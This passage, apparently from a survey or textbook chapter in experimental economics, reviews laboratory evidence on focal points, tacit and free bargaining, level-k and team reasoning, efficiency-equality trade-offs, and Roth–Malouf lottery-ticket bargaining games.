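| Larger payoff (smaller payoff $5) | Expected coordination rate | Mixed equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| $5.00 | 64% | 50.0% |
| $5.10 | 38% | 50.0% |
| $6.00 | 46% | 49.6% |
| $10.00 | 47% | 44.4% |

When the payoffs differed by just ten cents, the players did worse than if they had tossed coins. A randomly matched player could expect to earn $3.20 in the game with equal payoffs but only about $1.92 in the $5.10 game, even though matching choices paid slightly more in total.

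The players failed in different ways as the difference grew. In the $6 game, 67% of those in player 1's role chose Y and 61% of those in player 2's role chose X, so most people held out for their own favourite. In the $5.10 game, most people chose the option that favoured the other person, which prevents agreement just as effectively. Economists call this the "after you" effect. Overall, 52% of players in that game chose X and the coordination rate was 38%. If the two roles were equally common, these figures imply that about three-quarters of the players in each role favoured the other person.

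A famous landmark is a more compelling label than the letter X, but it did not solve the problem either. Crawford and colleagues also asked University of Chicago students to imagine choosing between the Sears Tower and the AT&T Building across the street, for $100 each or for $100 and $110. Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017), in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, point out that the tower stands out just as much with the extra $10 as without it. On their reading, the inequality makes people less likely to use the tower's prominence, even though they have plainly noticed it.

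People might take the label more seriously if more money depended on it. Parravano and Poulsen (2015), in *Stake Size and the Power of Focal Points in Coordination Games*, tested this with 288 students at the University of East Anglia. Each student received two slips of paper, one marked A and one marked B, and put one in an envelope. Each student played once, for one of six sets of payoffs.

| Payoffs for a match | Chose A | Expected coordination rate |
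|---|---|---|
| £0.50 each | 85% | 74.6% |
| £5 each | 83% | 71.6% |
| £15 each | 98% | 95.8% |
| £0.50 and £0.60 | 50% | 49.7% |
| £5 and £6 | 46% | 50.0% |
| £15 and £18 | 50% | 49.7% |

The largest stake produced nearly perfect coordination when interests coincided, but raising the stakes thirtyfold made no difference when they conflicted. Coordination rates then stayed very close to the mixed-equilibrium benchmark of 49.6%. Each version had only 48 players, so the experiment could have missed a small effect of the label under conflict, but it is very unlikely to have missed one as large as in the games with equal payoffs. Multiplying the payoffs also widened the gap between them, from 10p to £3. Parravano and Poulsen acknowledge that a game with payoffs of £15 and £16 would be a useful further test.

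### Claims on a bargaining table

X-Y games reduce bargaining to its logical structure and hardly resemble a negotiation. Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues used a design that looks more like one in *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems* (2013). Both players see a 9-by-9 grid, the bargaining table, with one player's base on the left and the other's on the right. Discs with money values lie on some of the other squares. Without communicating, each player chooses which discs to claim. Players earn the value of the discs they claimed, but if both claimed even one of the same discs, both earn nothing.

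Suppose there are two discs, worth £6 and £5. A player who claims neither earns nothing. If each player expects the other to claim at least one, claiming both is bound to cause a clash. Each player must therefore choose between the two discs, and both prefer the £6 one, so the game is another battle of the sexes. The cue is how close the discs are to the players' bases. In one version, each disc is closer to a different base, which suggests that players should take the disc on their own side. In the neutral version, both discs are in the middle column, equally far from both bases.

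Isoni and colleagues measured success by standardised efficiency, the share of the available money that the players could expect to collect between them. With two discs, this share equals the probability of agreement, so the mixed-equilibrium formula applies here too.

| Value of the discs | With nearness cue | Neutral | Mixed equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| £5 and £5 | 84.4% | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| £6 and £5 | 64.8% | 48.6% | 49.6% |
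| £8 and £3 | 51.4% | 45.7% | 39.7% |
| £10 and £1 | 36.9% | 35.0% | 16.5% |

The cue raised the agreement rate by 38 percentage points when the discs had equal values, by 16 at 6:5, and by 6 at 8:3. At 10:1 it added only 2 points, which was not statistically significant. In the 6:5 game, 76% of the players on the left and 78% of those on the right claimed the disc nearer to them, whichever player this favoured. So people sometimes accept the smaller share because of an arbitrary detail, as Schelling expected, but they become less willing as the sacrifice grows. Even in the neutral 10:1 game, players agreed about twice as often as the mixed equilibrium predicts, because more of them settled for the £1 disc.

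Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2025), in *Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games*, suggest several reasons why the cue works better on the bargaining table than in the X-Y game. Players in the X-Y game compare two complete distributions of money, so they see what each option gives the other person, while players at the bargaining table concentrate on what to claim. The letters X and Y are added to options that make sense without them, whereas a disc's position is part of the task of claiming it. Words such as "claim" and "agreement" also make players think of real bargaining, and a disc close to one's own base may seem to belong there.

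Nearness may also be a stronger cue than the letter X, since it produced more agreement even when payoffs were equal. But strength can't fully explain the difference, because in Parravano and Poulsen's £15 game the letter A produced 96% coordination without conflict and still failed completely with conflict. Ownership is a more plausible explanation, but it makes nearness less neutral than a letter, since a player who leaves the far disc alone may think that taking it would be wrong.

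Mehta, Starmer and Sugden had found a similar effect in a 1992 experiment with playing cards. Each player received four cards, and if the two hands together contained four aces, the players could divide £10 by each naming a demand. Of the players with two aces, 95% asked for £5. When the aces fell three to one, players could split the money equally or in proportion to the aces, £7.50 to £2.50. Even then, 52% of players with three aces and 48% of those with one asked for £5. A third of the players with one ace asked for only £2.50, but just 12% of those with three asked for £7.50, and another 24% asked for £6. Players were thus quite reluctant to use a random advantage, although those at a disadvantage often asked for less than half.

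In more complicated games, where Isoni and colleagues put four or eight discs on the table, players with a nearness cue still agreed considerably more often than those without one. They could also be cautious, claiming discs close to the middle column less often. Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2014) found in *Efficiency, Equality, and Labeling* that nearness matters less when players can see and answer each other's claims.

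### Conflict of interest or unequal payoffs

A battle of the sexes differs from pure coordination in two ways. The players rank the agreements differently, and every agreement leaves one of them with more than the other. Either difference could make people ignore a label. *The pizza night game* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) separates the two by using a game with unequal payoffs but no conflict over which agreement to reach.

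In their story, an Italian couple have to meet for dinner and cannot communicate. If she prefers pizza and he prefers steak, they are in a battle of the sexes. On pizza night, however, they are choosing between two equally good pizzerias, one of which is Italian. She will enjoy the meal more than he will, but neither of them cares which pizzeria it is. In the laboratory version, both discs on the bargaining table are worth the larger amount to the same player and the smaller amount to the other.

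Players agreed more often in the pizza night game than in the battle of the sexes, even when one of them stood to get £17 and the other £4. Isoni and colleagues concluded that conflict of interest is the main barrier to coordination, and they reported in the original paper that unequal payoffs did not interfere with the use of labels. In their survey they are more cautious and attribute part of the difficulty to inequality, because agreements were still somewhat less common than in pure coordination games. They also tested games in which one agreement was better than the other for both players, and unequal payoffs did not prevent people from choosing the better agreement there either. People who expect to earn less than their partner will evidently cooperate quite readily when no other agreement would reverse their positions.

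If conflict is the main problem, hiding it might help players agree. Experimenters tell both players what each agreement is worth to each of them, but real negotiators rarely know this. In *Focal Points and Payoff Information in Tacit Bargaining*, Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2017) therefore varied what players knew. Some players knew all the values, others knew only what each disc was worth to themselves, and a third group knew the two possible values but not which disc had which. Without full information, players could not tell whether their interests conflicted or whether the same agreement was best for both.

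Players did not rely more on nearness when the conflict was only a possibility, though the researchers had expected them to. Those who knew only their own values coordinated, if anything, slightly worse than players in an open battle of the sexes. Their private information could not help them match, but they found it hard to ignore. Players who knew neither disc's value relied more on nearness, though still less than players in pure coordination games. The unusually precise payoff information that players get in the laboratory is therefore unlikely to explain why conflict weakens focal points.

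### Labels for the players

A label can also single out one of the players, which may resolve a conflict more directly. Isoni and colleagues describe an experiment by Cooper and others (1993) in which an agreement gave one player 600 points and the other 200. In the ordinary game, the players reached the row player's preferred agreement in 19% of cases. In the mixed equilibrium, the row player insists on it with probability 3/4 and the column player concedes with probability 1/4, so they would reach it in 3/16 of cases, also about 19%.

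The experimenters then let the row player choose first, without revealing the choice to the column player. The order has no strategic significance, because the column player learns nothing, yet the players now reached the row player's favourite outcome in 62% of cases. The figure was 63% when the row player could instead have taken a safe payment of 100 points for each player. Both players would get more than that from any match, so turning it down gives no clue to what the row player will choose. Both versions only made the row player more prominent. When the row player could send a message, the figure rose to 96%, but this is little evidence about labels because the players were communicating.

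Real-life labels are harder to interpret. Holm (2000) told players in Sweden whether their partner was a man or a woman, and both men and women held out for their own preferred outcome more often when the partner was a woman. This helped mixed pairs coordinate but made pairs of women more likely to clash. In an American sample, only the women showed this effect. Holm called gender a focal point, but the players may have been acting on their attitudes to real men and women, which have nothing to do with equilibrium selection.

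Jackson and Xing (2014) compared participants from India and the United States. Players chose among three colours. Purple favoured one player, orange favoured the other, and green gave both the same intermediate amount. Without a conspicuous label, players most often chose green. When one of the unequal options was conspicuous, Indian participants were more likely than Americans to choose it. Americans responded more strongly when the equal option was conspicuous. The two samples therefore seem to differ in how far they let a label override equality, although, as with the ultimatum game, they are weak evidence of a difference between the countries.

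Small groups may be better than individuals at finding the focal point. Sitzia and Zheng (2019) had either individuals or teams of two play each role in some of the bargaining table games and X-Y games. Teams chose the focal option more often than individuals did, especially when the difference in payoffs was small. Many of Schelling's examples concern governments and armies, whose decisions are rarely made by one person.

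### Level-k reasoning and team reasoning

Researchers have proposed two theories of how people use labels and why conflict disrupts this. In level-k reasoning, each player assumes that the other thinks one step less than they do. A level-0 player acts on impulse, a level-1 player makes the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player makes the best reply to level 1, and so on. Level-0 players may exist only in other players' imaginations.

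*Overcoming coordination failure in games with focal points* (Rojo Arjona, Sitzia and Zheng, 2022) describes the version of the level-k model that Crawford and colleagues used. Level-0 players choose the option with the highest payoff for themselves with some probability p above one half, and they pay attention to the label only if the options give them the same payoff. When payoffs are equal, level-0 players are more likely to choose X, so level-1 players choose X in response, and so do players at every higher level.

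Even a small conflict changes this. A level-1 player expects the other to insist on their own favourite with probability p, so conceding earns pS on average and insisting earns (1 − p)L. The player concedes if p is greater than L/(L + S), which is 0.505 in the $5.10 game, 0.545 in the $6 game and 0.667 in the $10 game. Suppose p is 0.53. In the $5.10 game, conceding earns $2.65 on average and insisting about $2.40, so level-1 players concede. In the $6 game, insisting earns $2.82, so they insist, as they also do in the $10 game. Level-2 players expect this, so they insist in the $5.10 game and concede in the other two.

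This explains the "after you" effect without assuming that players are polite. A match in the $5.10 game requires one level-1 player and one level-2 player. If three-quarters of the players are at level 1 and a quarter at level 2, this happens with probability 2 × 0.75 × 0.25, or 37.5%, and the observed rate was 38%. But the same mixture would also give 37.5% in the $6 and $10 games, where the observed rates were 46% and 47%. The switch from conceding to insisting also requires p to lie between 0.505 and 0.545, a narrow range that nobody would have picked in advance. The theory does explain why higher stakes made no difference under conflict, because multiplying both payoffs by the same number leaves L/(L + S) unchanged.

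In team reasoning, players ask what would be best for the two of them together, and then do their own part. Bacharach's version represents the team's interest by a group utility function, which increases with both payoffs and treats the players alike. In the X-Y game, the payoffs ($5, $5.10) and ($5.10, $5) are therefore equally good for the team. The players only need to choose the same option, and the label makes X the obvious choice. A player who can use the label when payoffs are equal should also be able to use it when they differ by ten cents.

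The $5.10 result is therefore a serious problem for team reasoning as a general account. Its supporters reply that people reason as a team only when they identify with the group, which conflict makes less likely. Isoni and colleagues (2025) also suggest that someone who concedes may be making a sacrifice for the team. But anyone who thought carefully about what was best for the team would see that if both people concede, they get nothing.

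The nearness results fit neither theory well. If labels only break ties between equal payoffs, as in the level-k model, nearness should have no effect once the discs have different values, yet it raised agreement by 16 percentage points in the 6:5 game. Team reasoning predicts an effect as large as with equal discs, but the effect was less than half that size. People may well use different kinds of reasoning in different games. Van Elten and Penczynski studied messages in which participants recommended a choice to someone else, which give more direct evidence of reasoning than choices alone. They found more level-k reasoning in battles of the sexes and more team reasoning in pure coordination games.

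### Games that set the theories against each other

In most games with a conspicuous label, both team reasoning and level-k reasoning can explain why people choose it. Bardsley and others (2010) therefore constructed games in which the two theories predict different choices. In a typical one, players had to match on one of five options, four of which paid each player 10 and the fifth 9. The labels did not help players coordinate. Two people who pick at random among the four higher-paying options will match only a quarter of the time, for an average of 2.5 each. The fifth option is the only one that pays 9, so both players can single it out, and if both choose it, they each get 9. A team reasoner should therefore pick the fifth option, which a level-k reasoner should never choose.

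Large majorities chose the fifth option in Amsterdam, but players in Nottingham chose all five about equally often, which neither theory predicts. The two experiments had similar designs but used different labels, including in the pure coordination games that participants played in between. In Amsterdam, the focal points in those games were odd ones out. Bardsley and his co-authors speculate that this prepared players to see the odd payoff as a meeting point too. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, but Rojo Arjona and colleagues later found a similar carry-over in a different experiment.

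In one experiment, players had to choose the same slice of a pie. One slice was red and the rest were white, and the pie had 2, 3, 7 or 11 slices. When each participant saw only one size of pie, those with 11 slices chose red about 20% more often than those with 2, both in pure coordination and in games like the battle of the sexes. Neither level-k nor team reasoning, as usually stated, predicts that making an already conspicuous label more conspicuous will change players' choices. When participants saw all four sizes, they chose red more often in almost every game, and the number of slices no longer mattered. They apparently learned from the larger pies that the odd colour was useful and applied this to the smaller ones.

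Crawford and colleagues invented the pie game, which had three slices, one in a different colour from the others. Faillo and colleagues adapted it into 18 games with three circles of the same colour, so only the payoffs distinguished them. In each game in the following table, the third option is the best choice for a team. The other two are mirror images, and players choosing between them at random would match only half the time.

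| Experiment | First two options | Third option | Chose the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawford and colleagues (third option has its own colour) | (6, 5) and (5, 6) | (5, 5) | 90% |
| | (10, 5) and (5, 10) | (5, 5) | 83% |
| | (6, 5) and (5, 6) | (7, 5) | 29% |
| | (6, 7) and (7, 6) | (7, 5) | 7% |
| Faillo and colleagues (all the same colour) | (10, 9) and (9, 10) | (9, 9) | 69% |
| | (10, 9) and (9, 10) | (9, 8) | 5.6% |

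Level-k players should never choose (9, 9), because each player's highest payoff lies elsewhere and the best reply to someone who insists on their own highest payoff is to match their choice. Yet 69% of the players chose it, even though the alternatives paid both players at least as much. When the second player's payoff fell from 9 to 8, the option lost nearly all of that support, although it was still the best for the team. In the games with a coloured slice, raising one player's payoff from 5 to 7 cut the share choosing that slice from 90% to 29%. Players were willing to coordinate on an option that gave nobody an advantage, but mostly unwilling to coordinate on an unequal one, even when its colour singled it out.

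Across all 18 games, Faillo and colleagues found that team reasoning was more common when the best option for the team was more equal than the others. It was less common when each of the alternatives, considered separately, would have been better for both players. They doubt that any single theory will explain coordination. Some players may have chosen the equal options simply because they dislike inequality.

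An experiment that Isoni and colleagues reported in 2025 tested the theories again in a bargaining game, with one rule changed. They ran it at the same time as the 2013 experiment, with 100 other participants. If both players claimed the same disc, they now lost only that disc and kept whatever else they had claimed. A player could therefore never lose money by claiming every disc. Level-k players above level 0 should all do so, which leaves both players with nothing. Team reasoners should each claim about half the value.

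Between 35% and 63% of players claimed everything in each of the 24 games, and a majority did so in only four. Most of the others claimed a share from the most equal division that used up all the discs, and players favoured the discs on their own side of the table. This is good evidence that many people were not simply choosing the best reply to what they expected the other player to do. It is weaker evidence for team reasoning, because players who thought it unfair to take more than half, or who respected the other player's side of the table, would have made the same claims.

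## Free bargaining when the equal split is smaller

When two people divide a fixed sum, splitting it equally doesn't reduce the total, but in many real agreements it can. Two siblings who inherit a house can sell it and share the proceeds, or one of them can keep it and pay the other a small rent. If the house would sell for little, the unequal arrangement may be worth more in total. Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen (2018), in *Efficiency versus Equality in Bargaining*, studied how people settle such cases when they can talk freely.

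Their 112 participants at the University of East Anglia bargained in 22 situations, changing partners from round to round. The screen showed both players a list of contracts, each a pair of payoffs in points. Under (40, 120), player 1 gets 40 and player 2 gets 120. For two minutes the players could type messages and click on the contract they wanted, changing their choice as often as they liked. They reached an agreement once both had clicked on the same contract, and earned nothing if they didn't agree. The computer picked three rounds at random, and players were paid £1 for every 20 points they earned in those rounds.

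In half of the games, players could agree on an equal contract or on either of two unequal ones that mirrored each other, such as (40, 120) and (120, 40). In the other half, the experimenters removed one of the unequal contracts, so only one of the players had a chance to earn more than the other.

The table covers the games in which the equal contract was efficient. The ratio is what the favoured player gains from moving to an unequal contract, divided by what the other player loses. For (50, 50) and (40, 120), it is 70/10, or 7. The results are the percentages of pairs that chose the equal contract, chose an unequal one, or failed to agree.

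| Equal contract | Unequal contract | Ratio | Three contracts: equal / unequal / none | Two contracts: equal / unequal / none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (80, 80) | (40, 120) | 1 | 95 / 4 / 2 | 93 / 2 / 5 |
| (70, 70) | (40, 120) | 1.7 | 83 / 17 / 0 | 91 / 9 / 0 |
| (50, 50) | (40, 70) | 2 | 71 / 27 / 2 | 61 / 36 / 4 |
| (60, 60) | (40, 120) | 3 | 79 / 13 / 9 | 64 / 30 / 5 |
| (50, 50) | (40, 120) | 7 | 46 / 43 / 11 | 32 / 59 / 9 |
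| (50, 50) | (40, 240) | 19 | 36 / 51 / 13 | 30 / 61 / 9 |

Nearly everybody chose the equal split when it did not reduce the total payoff, and the share choosing it fell gradually as the reduction grew. Raising the favoured player's payoff from 70 to 240 made the unequal contracts far more unequal, yet more pairs chose them. Most people evidently cared more about their own earnings, or about the total, than about the gap between the two players' earnings.

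Selfish players who followed Nash's solution would choose the contract with the highest product of payoffs. This product is 4,900 for (70, 70), 4,800 for (40, 120) and 3,600 for (60, 60), so all of them would choose (70, 70) when it was available and none would choose (60, 60). But 79% of pairs with three contracts and 64% of those with two chose (60, 60). The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution selects the equal contract in every three-contract game in the table, including the last, where only 36% of pairs chose it. Both theories fit the data better if we assume that some players dislike inequality and others care about the total payoff, but they then predict little more than the direction of the changes.

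Pairs rarely chose the equal contract once it was inefficient. When the options included (40, 40) and (40, 120), so that the disadvantaged player would lose nothing by accepting the unequal contract, only about 4% of pairs with three contracts and 5% of those with two chose (40, 40). When the choice was between (50, 50) and (60, 240), 55 of 56 pairs took (60, 240) and the other pair failed to agree.

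The disadvantaged player in that game accepted 20% of the total, a share that responders in the ultimatum game often refuse. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, (60, 240) is worth 60 − 180a to that player, where a is the envy parameter. Anyone with an a above one third should therefore have preferred no agreement, and the average estimate from other experiments is higher than that. The player probably accepted because, as in the best-shot game, no reasonable fair alternative was available, since the only equal contract was worse for both players.

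### What a third contract changes

Nash's independence of irrelevant alternatives condition implies that if a pair would choose (50, 50) over both (40, 120) and (120, 40), it should still choose (50, 50) when (120, 40) is no longer available. Equal agreements should therefore be at least as common with two contracts as with three.

Equal agreements were less common without the mirror-image contract in 8 of the 11 comparisons. When the experimenters removed (120, 40) and left only (50, 50) and (40, 120), the share of equal agreements fell from 46% to 32%. Galeotti and colleagues call this a compromise effect. With all three contracts, (50, 50) lies between two outcomes that each favour one player, and a pair that cannot decide who should get 120 can settle on it. With only two contracts, (50, 50) no longer lies between opposing outcomes, so it is not a compromise in this sense.

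The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which compares each player's payoff with the most that player could get, can explain why it matters whether (120, 40) is available. When it is, the 40 that player 1 gets under (40, 120) is a third of player 1's best possible payoff. Without it, player 1 can get at most 50, and 40 is four-fifths of that. Player 2 then has the stronger complaint, because the equal contract would give player 2 only 50 out of a possible 120. The solution therefore switches from (50, 50) to (40, 120), while the Nash product is higher for an unequal contract in both cases.

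The effect is modest, and the evidence for it is only moderately strong. Across all the games, 39.6% of pairs with three contracts chose equality, against 35.0% of those with two. Galeotti and colleagues compared session averages because players within a session had met one another. That left seven observations, and the overall difference only just reached conventional significance (p = 0.05). Only two of the 11 individual comparisons were significant at that level, and neither was among the largest differences.

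### Rock-paper-scissors and appeals to the total

Players who wanted the larger total still had to decide who would get the larger share, and many pairs settled this by playing rock-paper-scissors. They agreed to type R, P or S when the on-screen timer reached a particular second, so that neither could wait to see the other's choice. The winner then got their preferred contract, and losers almost always went along with this although nothing obliged them to. Pairs used rock-paper-scissors in 25% of the three-contract games, and it accounted for nearly half of the unequal agreements in those games.

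A fair draw between (40, 120) and (120, 40) gives each player 80 on average. Like any coin toss between mirror-image agreements, it should satisfy both a utilitarian and an egalitarian, yet many pairs chose a smaller equal contract. In the game with (40, 240) and (240, 40), a draw would have given each player an even chance of £2 or £12 if the round counted for payment, but 36% of pairs took a certain £2.50 each instead. Risk aversion seems unlikely to explain this, since the loser of the draw would have been only 50p worse off. Some pairs may not have thought of drawing lots, or may have doubted that the loser would accept the result.

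Players almost never drew lots when there was only one unequal contract. When the contracts were (60, 60) and (40, 120), 30% of conversations included a stand-off between the two, and no pair used rock-paper-scissors to end it. People seem to accept chance for choosing between two equivalent claims, but not for settling disagreements in general.

With one unequal contract, players relied more on argument and generosity. When the choice was (50, 50) or (40, 120), 39% of conversations included an appeal to costs and benefits, such as the point that one player would gain more than the other would lose, while only 17% mentioned fairness or equality. Across the two-contract games, about 30% of unequal agreements began when a player proposed, unprompted, the contract that favoured the other. In several of these games the proposer gained as well, so some of the offers weren't really generous.

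The repeated rounds make this generosity harder to interpret. Each player was sometimes in the favoured position and sometimes not, so accepting 40 in one round may have seemed reasonable to someone who expected to get 120 in another. In the game with (50, 50) and (40, 120), 24% of conversations referred to earlier or later rounds, or to general rules for all rounds. These references were more common in conversations that ended without agreement, and partners met only about 1.5 times on average, so they had little chance to repay a particular person. But players could have expected to do better in other rounds without mentioning it. Two people who bargain only once may be less willing to accept the smaller share.

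### Efficiency first or equality first

Herreiner and Puppe (2010), in *Inequality Aversion and Efficiency with Ordinal and Cardinal Social Preferences*, found people much more willing to sacrifice money for equality. Their players negotiated over four indivisible objects, which they could divide in 16 ways. In one game, the two efficient divisions paid (66, 40) and (46, 75), and another division paid (45, 45). Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen (2015) report in *Focality and Efficiency-Equality Tradeoffs in Bargaining*, an earlier version of their paper, that 22 of the 48 pairs chose (45, 45), even though both players would have earned more from (46, 75), which 19 pairs chose.

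In an earlier version of their paper, *Equitable Allocations in Experimental Bargaining Games*, Herreiner and Puppe described a sequence of reasoning in which people begin with the most equal division, look for a change that makes nobody worse off, and accept it unless it creates too much inequality. An equal split can therefore influence the outcome even when people reject it. In the game above, (46, 75) improves on the equal split for both players, whereas (66, 40) would leave the second player 5 points worse off. When Herreiner and Puppe told players only how each player ranked the possible bundles, and not what the bundles were worth, the players were much less likely to give up efficiency to avoid inequality.

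The two experiments conflict on how readily people accept an inefficient equal split. The first player's gain of only 1 point for moving from (45, 45) to (46, 75) cannot fully explain the difference, because players in the contract experiment accepted (40, 120) over (40, 40) when they gained nothing. Compromise cannot explain it either, since only 4% of pairs chose (40, 40) when it lay between two mirror-image contracts. Perhaps an equal division is easier to find and defend among 16 divisions than to justify on a list of two or three contracts, where everyone can see that another contract is better.

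Experiments with the bargaining table, on which players claim discs of different values, suggest that players put efficiency before equality. In 2014, Isoni and colleagues tested a version in which players could see and respond to each other's claims. In one game, the discs were worth £11 in total, with £5 on each side and a £1 disc in the middle. Players could have followed the layout by taking £5 each and leaving the £1 disc unclaimed, but none of the 72 pairs did. About 94% of pairs divided the discs £6 to £5.

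Players did reduce inequality when it cost nothing. In some games, they could split £10 equally, but the layout of the discs suggested an unequal division. When the discs on the two sides were worth £6 and £4, 79% of pairs split the money equally and 12.5% followed the layout. When the sides were worth £7 and £3, 82% split the money equally and no pair divided it £7 to £3.

Neither order explains why 59% of pairs chose (40, 120) when the only other contract was (50, 50). Both contracts are efficient, so a pair that put efficiency first and equality second would choose (50, 50). A pair following Herreiner and Puppe's sequence would also choose (50, 50), because moving to (40, 120) makes one player worse off. Putting the largest total first would predict (40, 120), but it would also predict (40, 120) over (70, 70), and 91% of pairs preferred (70, 70).

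The bargaining table could not reveal this problem because its discs have a fixed total value, so every division that uses them all is both efficient and total-maximising. When experimenters separate the two properties, people seem to weigh equality against the total, and they give up more equality when the gain is large compared with the sacrifice.

People can be less likely to choose the efficient option when they cannot communicate. In an experiment by Bett, Poulsen and Poulsen (2016), which Isoni and colleagues describe in their survey, players chose simultaneously between (7, 6) and (6, 6). The second player got 6 either way, but only 60% of players in each role chose the unequal option, so two randomly paired players would choose the same option 52% of the time. When the equal option paid less than 6, the overwhelming majority chose (7, 6). Galeotti and colleagues' choice between (40,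 40) and (40, 120) has the same structure as the first game, and 98% of their pairs, who could communicate, reached an agreement. But the favoured player gained 80 points there instead of 1, so communication may not fully explain the higher agreement rate.

### Does a deadline bring the labels back?

Schelling thought that labels would still matter when people could talk. He imagined negotiations that end at a fixed time, which he called a "midnight bell". Just before the bell, each side has to act without time to see the other's response, so the two are playing a tacit game. Either side can force this game by refusing to agree earlier. If both know what they would get in it, neither will accept less than that beforehand. A label that settles the tacit game should therefore also settle the negotiation that leads up to it.

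The 2014 bargaining table had a 90-second deadline. Until then, each player could see both players' claims, add or cancel claims, and tick a box to accept the current position. Players could not send written messages. If time ran out, the claims then in force decided the payoffs, so a player could still prevent a clash by conceding in the last few seconds.

When players made live claims on discs worth £6 and £5, each closer to a different player, 97% of pairs agreed to take one disc each. The expected agreement rate in the tacit version was 65%. When both discs lay in the middle, so that nearness gave no cue, 94% of pairs still took one disc each. Isoni and colleagues cite Farrell's (1987) analysis of how this can happen in a battle of the sexes game. Players in identical positions may happen to send different messages, and they can then use that difference to agree.

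Nearness affected who got more, but much less than in the tacit game. In live bargaining, both players took the disc closer to them in 58% of pairs and the farther one in 39%. At the rates observed in the tacit game, both would take the closer disc in 59% of pairs and the farther one in 5%. Both players would therefore take the closer disc in about 92% of successful tacit agreements, compared with 60% of live ones.

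Schelling's argument fails here because the tacit game has no dependable outcome. At the rates seen in the tacit game, a player who waited until the last moment could expect about £3.82 if the label favoured them and £3.28 if it did not. Either way of sharing the discs gives both players at least £5, so the prospect of a tacit ending gives them good reason to agree but doesn't help them choose between the two divisions. His argument would be stronger if players could be nearly certain that both would follow the label at the end.

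Agreement was harder with discs worth £8 and £3. About 19% of pairs failed to agree without the nearness cue and 24% with it. Galeotti and colleagues note in their 2015 version that only slightly more than 40% of pairs in these games had agreed with ten seconds left. Many players held out in the hope that the other would give way, so the deadline mattered much as Schelling expected. The cue hardly affected who got the £8 disc, which went to the favoured player in 39% of pairs and to the other player in about 35%.

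Isoni and colleagues offer a model in which a label can change who gets more without making agreement easier. Some players always hold out, some always give way, and others hold out only when the label favours them. The last group shifts money towards the favoured side. But if the label favours one of them and the other player always holds out, the label may cause a clash.

Pairs in the contract experiment failed less often, even when the unequal payoffs were further apart. With contracts of (50, 50), (60, 240) and (240, 60), 14% of pairs failed to agree, although nearly half of the agreements came in the last 30 seconds. Written messages may have helped these players agree, and 35% of pairs in this game used rock-paper-scissors. Galeotti and colleagues suggest another possible explanation, that players find the smaller share easier to accept because they compare 60 with the 50 they would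 get under the equal contract instead of with nothing. An experiment with written messages but no equal contract would help to separate these explanations.

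## Dividing lottery tickets for unequal prizes

In the contract experiments, players disagreed about how important equality was, but everyone could see which contract was the equal one. It is less clear which division is equal when people divide something that is worth more to one of them than to the other. Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf introduced a game in 1979 that makes this difficulty precise. Two players divide 100 lottery tickets, each of which gives its holder a 1% chance of winning their own prize, and the two prizes may differ. If the players don't agree in time, neither gets any tickets.

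Suppose one player's prize is $20 and the other's is $5. With 50 tickets each, they have the same chance of winning, but the $20 player can expect $10 on average and the $5 player only $2.50. To give them equal expected money, the $20 player's share p has to satisfy

20p = 5(1 − p),

so p = 0.2. The $20 player then gets 20 tickets, the $5 player gets 80, and each can expect $4. Both divisions treat the players equally, one in chances and the other in money, and they are 30 tickets apart.

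Nash's solution is a 50:50 split of the tickets, whatever the prizes. Roth and Malouf (1982), in *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining*, explain why lottery tickets make this prediction definite. Nash's theory depends on players' attitudes to risk, which experimenters usually cannot observe. But in this game a player either wins the prize or does not. If winning has a utility of 1 and not winning has a utility of 0, a share p of the tickets has an expected utility of exactly p, however cautious the player is. The Nash product is therefore p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half. With gains measured in dollars and prizes of $20 and $5, the product is 20p × 5(1 − p), or 100p(1 − p), which peaks at the same point.

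The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is also 50:50, because the most either player could get is all 100 tickets. A 20:80 split requires a rule that compares the two players' money, such as the egalitarian function applied to dollars. Nash's theory also implies that the outcome should not depend on whether the players know each other's prizes.

### Who knows the prizes

In one game of the 1979 experiment, players bargained by typed message for prizes of $1.25 and $3.75, so equal expected money required giving 75% of the lottery tickets to the player with the smaller prize. Among the 11 pairs who knew both prizes, that player received 34.6 more tickets on average, a split of about 67 to 33. Among the 8 pairs in which each player knew only their own prize, the player with the larger prize received 2.5 more tickets on average. Roth (1986), in *Laboratory Experimentation in Economics*, adds that when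 players knew both prizes, their agreements tended to cluster around either equal chances of winning or equal expected money.

A later experiment by Roth and Malouf suggests that Nash's solution does not explain the 50:50 splits among players who knew only their own prizes, although it predicts them. Players divided chips that they could exchange for money. In one game, player 1 could have up to 150 chips and player 2 up to 75, and player 1 gave up two chips for each extra chip player 2 received. Nash's solution gives player 1 75 chips and player 2 37.5. Players who knew only what their own chips were worth mostly agreed on 50 each, and the average gap was less than 8 chips. They were evidently equalising the number of chips, the only quantity both could see. When both knew that player 2's chips were worth three times as much as player 1's, they moved most of the way towards equal money.

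In 1981, Roth, Malouf and Murnighan tested whether any visible quantity would have the same effect as money. They described the prizes in chips, and some players knew how many chips the other's prize contained but not what those chips were worth. They could make every argument about chips that players in the 1979 experiment could make about money. But Roth and Schoumaker (1982) report in *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining* that these players tended to split the tickets equally, regardless of the number of chips. In their survey, Isoni and colleagues instead report that players equalised their expected chips, but Roth's account is probably more reliable because he helped to run the experiment.

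Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, then tested whose knowledge of the prizes mattered. One player's prize was $20 and the other's was $5, and each knew their own. They varied who knew both prizes and whether this was common knowledge, meaning that both players know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on. The table shows how often pairs failed to agree, as reported in the lecture slides *Nash Bargaining*.

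| Who knew both prizes | Common knowledge | Not common knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Neither player | 14% | 8% |
| Only the $20 player | 20% | 17% |
| Only the $5 player | 19% | 33% |
| Both players | 17% | 26% |

The agreements depended mainly on what the $5 player knew. When the $5 player did not know the other prize, agreements clustered around 50:50, even if the $20 player knew both. When the $5 player knew it, a second cluster appeared at 20:80. Roth reports that when both players knew the prizes, and when neither did, the average agreements were similar to those of 1979.

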